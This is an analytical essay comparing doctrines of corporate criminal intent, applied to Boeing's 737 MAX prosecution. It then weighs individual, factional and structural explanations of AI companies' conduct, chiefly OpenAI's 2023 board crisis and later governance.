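Most serious crimes require a guilty mind, such as knowledge or an intention to deceive, so courts need a rule for deciding when a company has one. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) describes two main approaches in common-law countries. Under the first, the company's mind is that of the people who direct it. Under the second, a court may combine what different employees know.

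In Tesco v Nattrass (1971), the leading English case on the directing mind, the House of Lords held that only those at the top who directed the company's affairs counted as the company itself. A Tesco supermarket had advertised packets of washing powder at a reduced price, run out of them and put out others at the full price, and the shop's manager had failed to notice. The law allowed Tesco a defence if the offence was another person's fault and the company had taken proper care. The Lords decided that the manager of one shop among hundreds was "another person".

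This is close to the individualist view, since the company is guilty only if some particular senior person is. Oddly, it makes large companies harder to convict than small ones. Tesco's directors weren't involved in stocking the washing powder, as the owner of a single shop would have been. The manslaughter prosecution of the ferry company after the Zeebrugge disaster also failed, in 1990, because prosecutors couldn't prove the offence against anyone senior enough.

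Parliament has since moved away from the rule in stages. A 2007 Act lets a court convict a company of manslaughter if the way its senior managers organised its work was a substantial part of a gross failure of care. Since December 2023, a company has also been guilty of fraud and other economic crimes if a senior manager commits them within the scope of her authority. A senior manager is anyone with a significant role in running all or a substantial part of the business. In February 2025, the government introduced a bill to extend this liability to all offences. Since September 2025, a large company has been guilty of failing to prevent fraud if an employee commits a fraud intended to benefit it, unless the company had reasonable procedures to prevent it.

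American federal law has long been stricter. A company is liable for the crime of any employee, however junior, who acts within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company.

A US appeal court went further in US v Bank of New England (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. A customer repeatedly presented several cheques at once, each for less than that but together for more, and the bank filed no reports. It argued that no single employee had known both the facts and the law. The court approved a jury instruction that if one employee knows one part of the requirement and others know the rest, the bank knows all of it. The court didn't treat this as enough for guilt, because the offence had to be wilful, but the jury also had evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties. Later American courts have mostly refused to combine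 several employees' innocent knowledge into an intention to deceive.

One difficulty with adding up employees' knowledge is that a large company then "knows" an enormous number of things that nobody in it could have put together. Perrier suggests measuring how easily the company could have found a fact. Each way of finding it scores (1 − e)/(1 + T/τ), where T is the time it takes, τ is a reference time suited to the case and e is the chance of error. The company's score is the best it could have achieved, and it counts as knowing the fact if that score passes a threshold. If τ is one day and the chance of error is 10 percent, a search that takes a day scores 0.45, while a better search system that takes a hundredth of a day scores about 0.89. This seems a sensible way to judge whether a company ought to have known something, but saying that the company did know it stretches the word.

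Australia's federal criminal code comes closest to holding the structure itself responsible. It allows a court to find a company at fault if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or if the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. The code defines culture as an attitude, policy, rule or practice in the company or the relevant part of it. Prosecutors have seldom used these provisions, perhaps because the prevailing attitude in a department is harder to prove than what one manager wrote in an email.

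The High Court of Australia took up a related idea in Productivity Partners v ACCC (2024), a civil case about a college whose students paid with government loans. Recruiters had been signing up people who didn't understand what they were agreeing to. The college used to phone new students to check that they understood, and it withdrew those who never engaged with their courses. It dropped both safeguards, and its income from unsuitable students rose. The court held that the college had acted unconscionably. One of the judges, James Edelman, drew on the legal scholar Elise Bant's argument that a company shows its intentions through its systems. On her view, a court can ask what a process is plainly set up to do without finding a person who had that aim. But the court also upheld the finding against a senior executive who had been knowingly involved.

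### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) attributes the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes Boeing had made to the software.

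In January 2021, the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. It alleged that two Boeing employees had intentionally misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decided how much training pilots would need. The same day, it filed an agreement to defer the prosecution, in which Boeing admitted responsibility. The settlement came to about $2.5 billion. According to Reuters (2022), the department said that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct.

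Prosecutors charged only one person, Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the MAX. They said he had misled the FAA about training, and that this spared the company penalty payments to its airline customers worth tens of millions of dollars (Koenig 2022, *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA*). His lawyers called him a scapegoat. In March 2022, a jury took less than two hours to acquit him. It apparently accepted that Boeing's engineers had never told him about changes that made the software more powerful, according to AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case*. One juror thought it was more a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication", *Flying* reported, a description that closely matches the problem of many hands.

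The case against the company went on for years. The Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* gives the main steps.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The judge rules that Boeing's conspiracy directly harmed the people who died |
| May 2024 | Prosecutors find that Boeing has broken the 2021 agreement by failing to run a proper programme against fraud |
| July 2024 | Boeing and prosecutors submit a guilty plea |
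| December 2024 | The judge rejects the plea agreement |
| May 2025 | Prosecutors agree not to prosecute |
| November 2025 | The judge dismisses the charge |

The rejected plea would have given Boeing three years' probation, a $243.6 million fine and an independent monitor (Fortune, 2024). Under the 2025 agreement, the company promised to pay or invest $1.1 billion and could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor (Fortune, 2025). The families' lawyer wrote that the judge thought this deal was not in the public interest but saw no legal basis for blocking it (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge in March 2026. In May, it declined to rehear the case (Curley, 2026).

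The civil courts have gone further against the company. In August 2026, Naoise Connolly Ryan heard Boeing admit in open court that it was fully responsible for the 2019 737 Max crash in Ethiopia that killed her husband (Finn, 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash feels vindicated*). A federal jury awarded $29 million to the family of a UN engineer who died in the crash (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*).

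Boeing's directors have mostly avoided personal liability. Shareholders sued them for failing to oversee the MAX's safety, and the directors settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. In August 2026 a Delaware court dismissed another suit against directors and officers over the panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*.

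### What each doctrine would have found

Other legal systems might have treated the same events quite differently. The table assumes that prosecutors were right about senior management.

| Rule | What a court would look for | Likely result for Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Directing mind | A director or top executive who meant to deceive the FAA | Not guilty |
| British senior-manager rule | A fraud by someone who ran a substantial part of the business | Probably not guilty, since a chief technical pilot is too junior |
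| British failure-to-prevent rule | A fraud by any employee, and no reasonable procedures against it | Guilty if the court found that an employee had committed fraud |
| American employer liability | Any employee who meant to deceive the FAA, partly for Boeing's benefit | Guilty on its own admission, but uncertain at a trial |
| Collective knowledge | What the engineers and the pilots knew between them | It knew that the FAA had the wrong information, but this doesn't prove intent |
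| Australian corporate culture | Practices that encouraged or tolerated misleading the FAA | Possibly guilty, even if no employee meant to deceive |
| Intention shown by systems | What Boeing's process for dealing with the FAA was set up to do | Possibly guilty, if the process reliably kept bad news from the FAA |

The acquittal matters a great deal for the third and fourth rows. Boeing had admitted to a conspiracy, but a jury then found Forkner, the main person accused of it, not guilty. The two results are compatible, because prosecutors had to prove Forkner's guilt beyond reasonable doubt, whereas Boeing chose to admit its part in return for a deal. The charge also involved a second employee, who was never tried. Still, if the jury was right that the engineers hadn't told Forkner, there may have been no fraud by anyone, because the people who knew about the software weren't the ones who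 spoke to the FAA.

Only the last two rules fit that story well, and the evidence for them is mixed. In the 2025 agreement it drafted, the Department of Justice said Boeing's controls against fraud had been inadequate at the time. Boeing also stood to lose money if the FAA required more training. But weak controls and a financial motive are common in large companies, so a court would also need to see how Boeing's staff dealt with the FAA on other matters. In the Australian college's case, the change of process and the rise in income were both on record.

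### Fines and prison

A fine on a company may not punish the people who did wrong. Suppose that a manager can earn her firm $20 million by deceiving a regulator, with a 10 percent chance that the firm will have to pay a $300 million fine. On average the firm loses $10 million, before paying her bonus. The bonus is 5 percent of the $20 million, or $1 million. She also owns 0.1 percent of the firm's shares, which lose her about $11,000 on average. If she cares only about the money, the risk of a fine won't stop her. The shareholders pay any fine, including those who bought their shares after the deception.

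But the fine gives shareholders a reason to change the bonus or check her work, and they are better placed to do so than a prosecutor. Fines work badly when shareholders are too scattered to act, or when the company treats settlements as a running cost.

A prison sentence would frighten the manager more, but it would leave the bonus scheme in place for her successor. Similarly, dismissing Thiokol's managers after the Challenger disaster would not have changed how NASA accepted risks. Prosecutors also tend to charge the people who signed the documents, who may be less to blame than those who set the targets. If the jury had convicted Forkner, many people might have thought the matter settled, although the gap between the engineers and the pilots would have been just as wide.

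Boeing's settlements changed its structure. Under the 2021 agreement, the Department of Justice credited it with creating a safety committee of the board and having all its engineers report through the chief engineer. Three years later, prosecutors decided its anti-fraud programme was still inadequate, and a panel had blown out of one of its aircraft. The blowout resulted from a manufacturing fault, not fraud, so it is weak evidence about the settlement. The prosecutors' finding is stronger evidence that the settlement fell short. By 2025 they thought Boeing had taken considerable steps to improve. It is impossible to tell from one company whether threatening individuals or threatening another fine would have made it improve sooner.

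The two worries are easier to reconcile if some individuals are responsible for the structure itself. Thompson calls this design responsibility. He proposes that investigators separate individual mistakes from structural faults, then assign named people to monitor the structure and change it or recommend changes. If the structure fails again, everyone will know whose job it was to fix it. British banks have had to do something similar since 2016, when regulators began requiring a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities.

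More overseers aren't always better. Mohsen and Naumov prove that if control can be divided so that at least two agents are responsible for every harmful outcome, then two agents are enough to achieve this. The proof assumes that agents know what the others have done and what will follow from it, but the people who approved the battery did not know this.

Thompson thinks that overseers need both independence and knowledge of the organisation, but that each tends to undermine the other. An outsider may not know where to look, and an insider may not want to report the friends who keep her informed. The dispute over Boeing's monitor was partly about this. The independent monitor in the rejected plea agreement would have had less reason to please the company. A consultant whom Boeing picks may learn more from its staff, but has more reason to please Boeing, which can pick someone else next time.

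## Rival explanations of how AI companies behave

In 2023 the directors of OpenAI had the independence that Thompson wants in overseers. Most of them owned no shares in the company, and they could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, at will. They dismissed him on 17 November. Four days later they agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

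Some observers explain this by the character of a few people, others by a split between camps inside the company, and others by how OpenAI was set up. The public knows more about it than about most boardroom quarrels because Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company for abandoning its charitable purpose, and many of the people involved testified in spring 2026. The trial did not settle who was right, because the jury rejected Musk's claims for being filed too late and did not rule on their merits (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026).

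### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Computing power turned out to be very expensive, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that could take investors' money but capped their profits. The nonprofit's board still governed everything, and Microsoft committed $13 billion without getting a seat on it (Allyn, 2023, *How OpenAI's origins explain the Sam Altman drama*). Three of the six board members, Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. The other three, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, came from outside.

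Complaints about Altman had been building for at least a year. In September 2022 Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, wrote a list of them, including "constant panic" and priorities that kept changing, Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. Sutskever later wrote the board a 52-page document, based partly on screenshots and other material from Murati. He testified that it accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

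The outside directors had their own grievances, several of which appear in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey. Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, but Toner found out that it had approved only one. The directors were also surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it.

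| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2023 | Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo sign a document that dismisses Altman and makes Murati interim chief executive |
| 17 November | The board announces the dismissal |
| Night of 19–20 November | The board replaces Murati, who is trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch |
| 20 November | Most of the staff threaten to move to Microsoft. Murati is the first to sign their letter, and Sutskever signs too |
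| 21 November | The board agrees to rehire Altman, and a new board forms |
| March 2024 | The new board endorses the decision to rehire Altman and gives him back his seat |

Allyn counts 702 signatures from 770 employees, and Field more than 750.

### Altman, Sutskever and Murati

If individuals explain the crisis, it should have gone differently with other people in the same posts. Altman's dismissal fits this explanation well. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". According to Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk, nobody has more to lose* (2026), Toner testified that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" and that there was "no one single cause". Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, reports that Murati said under oath that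 Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip a safety review.

Others had come to the same view earlier. Dario Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded a rival, Anthropic. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a *New Yorker* investigation in which Amodei's notes include the sentence "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". Altman answered, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board".

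Sutskever's vote was decisive. Four of the six directors, him included, voted to remove Altman. If Sutskever had sided with Altman and Brockman, the board would have split three to three.

Murati may have mattered just as much to what followed. The directors needed her to make the decision look legitimate, but she didn't tell her staff that her own complaints had contributed to it. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not moved quickly to bring Altman back, according to the Chinese news site iFeng (2026). They disagree about whether she did the right thing, but both think her choice made a large difference.

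Altman's own efforts probably mattered too. *The New Yorker* reports that he set up a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house and spent more than twelve hours a day on calls. A chief executive with fewer allies might have collected far fewer signatures.

This reading has trouble explaining why Murati and Sutskever helped to build the case against Altman and then signed the letter asking for him back. Neither seems to have come to think more highly of him. In 2026 Murati stood by her criticisms, and Sutskever confirmed that he had accused Altman of lying. Their opinion of him therefore can't explain the reversal. They more likely signed because they now expected the company to collapse. Murati told the court she had been worried about it "completely blowing up", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Wanting to save the company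 is still an individual's motive, but hundreds of people acted the same way within a few days, and most of them had no part in the quarrel.

### The tribes

Altman wrote of "tribes" at OpenAI in a 2019 email to staff, the Columbia Journalism Review notes. Allyn describes two in 2023, one that wanted to serve humanity rather than shareholders and one that wanted to use investors' money to release products as fast as possible. Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* gave a similar explanation almost at once, with researchers who feared the technology on one side and the entrepreneurs and investors who paid for it on the other. The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* called the split a religious schism.

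Some evidence supported this. After ChatGPT came out, hundreds of people joined OpenAI, many from product, sales and marketing, whereas earlier staff had come from research and AI safety (Fortune (2024)). Altman had also reportedly confronted Toner over an academic paper he thought too critical of OpenAI and too kind to Anthropic, and then tried to get her off the board.

If factions explain the crisis, the safety camp should have supported the dismissal, the directors should have acted out of concern about risk, and the losing side should have lost ground afterwards. The last prediction fits best. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, and in 2024 OpenAI dissolved a team it had set up the year before to work on controlling very powerful AI. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but four people who worked on the team or closely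 with it told *The New Yorker* that it got 1 or 2 percent. While Altman was out, the remaining directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI after a dispute about safety. Anthropic would have taken over the leadership.

The staff letter asking for Altman's return fits the factional explanation much less well. By Allyn's count, 91 percent of the staff signed it. Even if only a fifth of them had belonged to a safety faction, more than half of that faction must have signed. Sutskever, one of the strongest advocates of caution in the company, also signed. D'Angelo voted for the dismissal and kept his seat. Murati said her concerns were "completely management related" and testified that she had wanted Altman to stay.

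The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board. According to OpenAI's summary, the review found that the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because they were worried about product safety, the pace of the company's work or its finances. This would count heavily against the factional reading if the review was thorough, but thezvi calls it "mostly fake". OpenAI did not release the full review, and the people who commissioned it had an interest in finding that they could keep Altman. Trust and safety are also hard to separate here, because some of the false statements Altman was accused of making were about safety reviews, and a director who believed he had misled her about them would have reason both to distrust him and to worry about safety.

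The people who removed Altman look more like one of March's coalitions than a faction. Toner wanted proper oversight, while Sutskever thought Altman's conduct was unsuited to building safe AI. They agreed on this one decision, but Sutskever switched sides three days later.

### A board without the money

On the structural reading, any board in the position of OpenAI's would have had to give way after dismissing a chief executive whom the staff and the main investor wanted to keep, whatever he had done. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but Microsoft supplied the money and much of the computing power, and the staff could leave. Many employees also stood to lose a lot of money. At one point a share offering was expected to value OpenAI at nearly $90 billion, which would have made a hundredth of a percent of the company worth nearly $9 million on paper. The outside directors held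 no shares.

The way the staff's threat grew supports this. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, guaranteed a job to anyone at OpenAI who wanted to leave, and Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, thinks this forced the board to act. The guarantee reduced the risk of signing the letter and gave even people who agreed with the board a reason to sign. An engineer might think the directors are right but expect most of her colleagues to go. She can stay at a company with no engineers and nearly worthless shares, or go to Microsoft with everyone else. She signs, which gives the next person even more reason to expect an exodus. A few hundred people who wanted Altman back could have produced 702 signatures in this way, so the letter is poor evidence of how many employees trusted him.

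Structure is much worse at explaining why the board dismissed Altman in the first place. Microsoft's money and the staff's shares were already there on 16 November, the day before the dismissal, and anyone reasoning only from them would have expected the directors to keep him. WilmerHale found that the four directors who dismissed him did not foresee how much they would destabilise the company, which is a fact about them as individuals.

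OpenAI's directors also handled Altman's dismissal badly. Nadella testified that nobody warned him, although Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and that it was "amateur city, as far as I was concerned" (Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*). Murati and other executives threatened to quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within thirty minutes, but the directors were still reluctant to give their reasons. A board with the same powers might have succeeded if it had spoken to Microsoft first, shown the staff some of its evidence and secured Murati's support. Apple forced out Steve Jobs in 1985, and he did not return for more than ten years. Structure made Altman's return likely, but I don't think anyone can show that it was inevitable.

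People who think companies are agents must explain who spoke for OpenAI during those days. Under its rules, the board did. But on Pettit's account, a spokesperson's words create a company's intention because the staff are ready to act on them, and OpenAI's staff refused to act on the board's. The directors had apparently told the executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever, who had voted with them, said at the trial that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure" (ABC7 News). It is hard to say what OpenAI as a whole intended for its chief executive that weekend, or whether it intended anything.

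### Whether AI companies have to seek profit

Some writers on AI policy argue that people should treat AI developers as ordinary profit-seeking companies, whatever their founders intend. They reason that a developer has to train very expensive models to stay among the leaders, and that only large technology companies and big investors can pay for them. Those backers will not spend billions on a model that the developer might hold back for altruistic reasons. On this view, a developer that puts its mission first loses its funding to one that doesn't, and unusual corporate structures last only until they get in the way of raising money.

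Sutskever supported the first step at the trial, telling the judge, "If there is no funding, there is no big computer." OpenAI's later history fits the rest fairly well. In October 2025 it reorganised as a for-profit company in which the nonprofit holds 26 percent, and the two have nearly the same directors. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, writes that the nonprofit's board is still in control but that its new members are pressing harder for investor returns.

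The profit argument is less useful for predicting particular decisions. In September 2026 Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because concerns about AI safety made it the wrong time (Fortune). The company may have been giving up money for the sake of its mission, but Altman may also have expected a better price later or wanted to reassure regulators. Someone who believes the profit argument can always find a reason of this kind. Testing the argument would require a decision in which profit clearly conflicts with the founders' aims. Similar behaviour by several AI companies would not be enough, since managers also copy each other.

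On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many people inside these companies therefore want something other than the fastest possible progress. Their appeal to a government suggests they doubted that their employers would slow down alone. That doubt fits the profit argument, but they would also have had it if their employers cared nothing for money and only feared that a less careful rival would get ahead.

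### Whether researchers have more power than chief executives

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that the people who build AI have more power over it than chief executives do, because AI specialists are scarce. One told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has since grown, but standout researchers can earn $5 million or more a year, and a company that loses them may not recover. The author admits that perhaps no employee can stop a release alone, that executives control the budgets, and that others replace those who resign.

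An early episode at OpenAI supports the argument. According to *The New Yorker*, executives once discussed getting countries to compete to fund the company, and dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting. Staff showed their power most dramatically in the crisis of 2023, but they used it to bring back a chief executive, and they needed Microsoft's offer to make their threat credible. The team that was promised a fifth of the computing power had much less success. When Jan Leike, one of its leaders, complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point.

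In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

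Whichever account is right, OpenAI was willing to lose three researchers. The Brookings argument is mainly about what researchers can do together, so this doesn't refute it, but it does suggest that their power depends on what they work on and how many would leave with them. Losing the people who train its next model sets a company back at once, while the loss of safety researchers may have no noticeable effect for years. The dismissals also fit more than one explanation. A manager may have wanted to get rid of three critics, or the company may have applied a confidentiality rule as it would have to anyone. Knowing how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke the same rule would help to distinguish these explanations.

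### Companies that follow one person's will

Observers often say that Meta does what its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, wants, and that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, does what Musk wants. If so, companies controlled by one person should differ from each other more than companies run by committees do, because nobody tempers the leader's peculiarities. If competition determines what companies do, they should all behave much alike. There are too few companies controlled by one person to test this properly.

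The plan Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public gives control to a small group. Fortune reported that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1 percent of the vote through a single share held by their holding company, so they can outvote all other shareholders combined. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

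Shareholders who want higher returns can't outvote Anthropic's founders, which weakens one step of the profit argument. But they can refuse to buy more shares when Anthropic next needs money. OpenAI's directors had all the votes they needed in 2023 and still lost. Anthropic's founders are probably in a stronger position, since they run the company and hired many of its staff, whereas most of OpenAI's directors were outsiders.

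The arrangement does not put one person in charge either. If the seven settle disagreements by majority vote, any four of them can decide, and a different rule could give a different result with the same people. The Trust could also elect directors whom the founders dislike. A good test would be a decision that the founders want but that would cost investors a great deal. If the founders went through with it and Anthropic could still raise money, that would be evidence that founders' intentions can matter even at this scale.

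### Witnesses with something to gain

A few cases like these can't settle whether individuals, factions or structure generally decide what companies do. Nearly everything known about the main case comes from people with an interest in it. Murati and Sutskever now run their own AI companies, and Sutskever's stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion when he testified. Nadella was defending Microsoft's investment. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had been extremely concerned that ChatGPT was released without the board being told. She works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. Musk owns a competitor. Altman was defending his job, and says he doesn't remember several conversations that others describe.

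Even honest witnesses would not solve the problem, because the crisis happened only once and nobody can rerun it with a different chief technology officer or without Microsoft's offer. Research on how much chief executives matter on average wouldn't show how much Altman mattered that week. An anonymous poll of OpenAI's staff on 18 November, before most of them knew what their colleagues or Microsoft would do, would have been better evidence than the letter. Altman's personal following would explain most of the signatures if nine-tenths of staff had already wanted him back, but Microsoft's offer and the fear of being left behind would explain more if only a third had.
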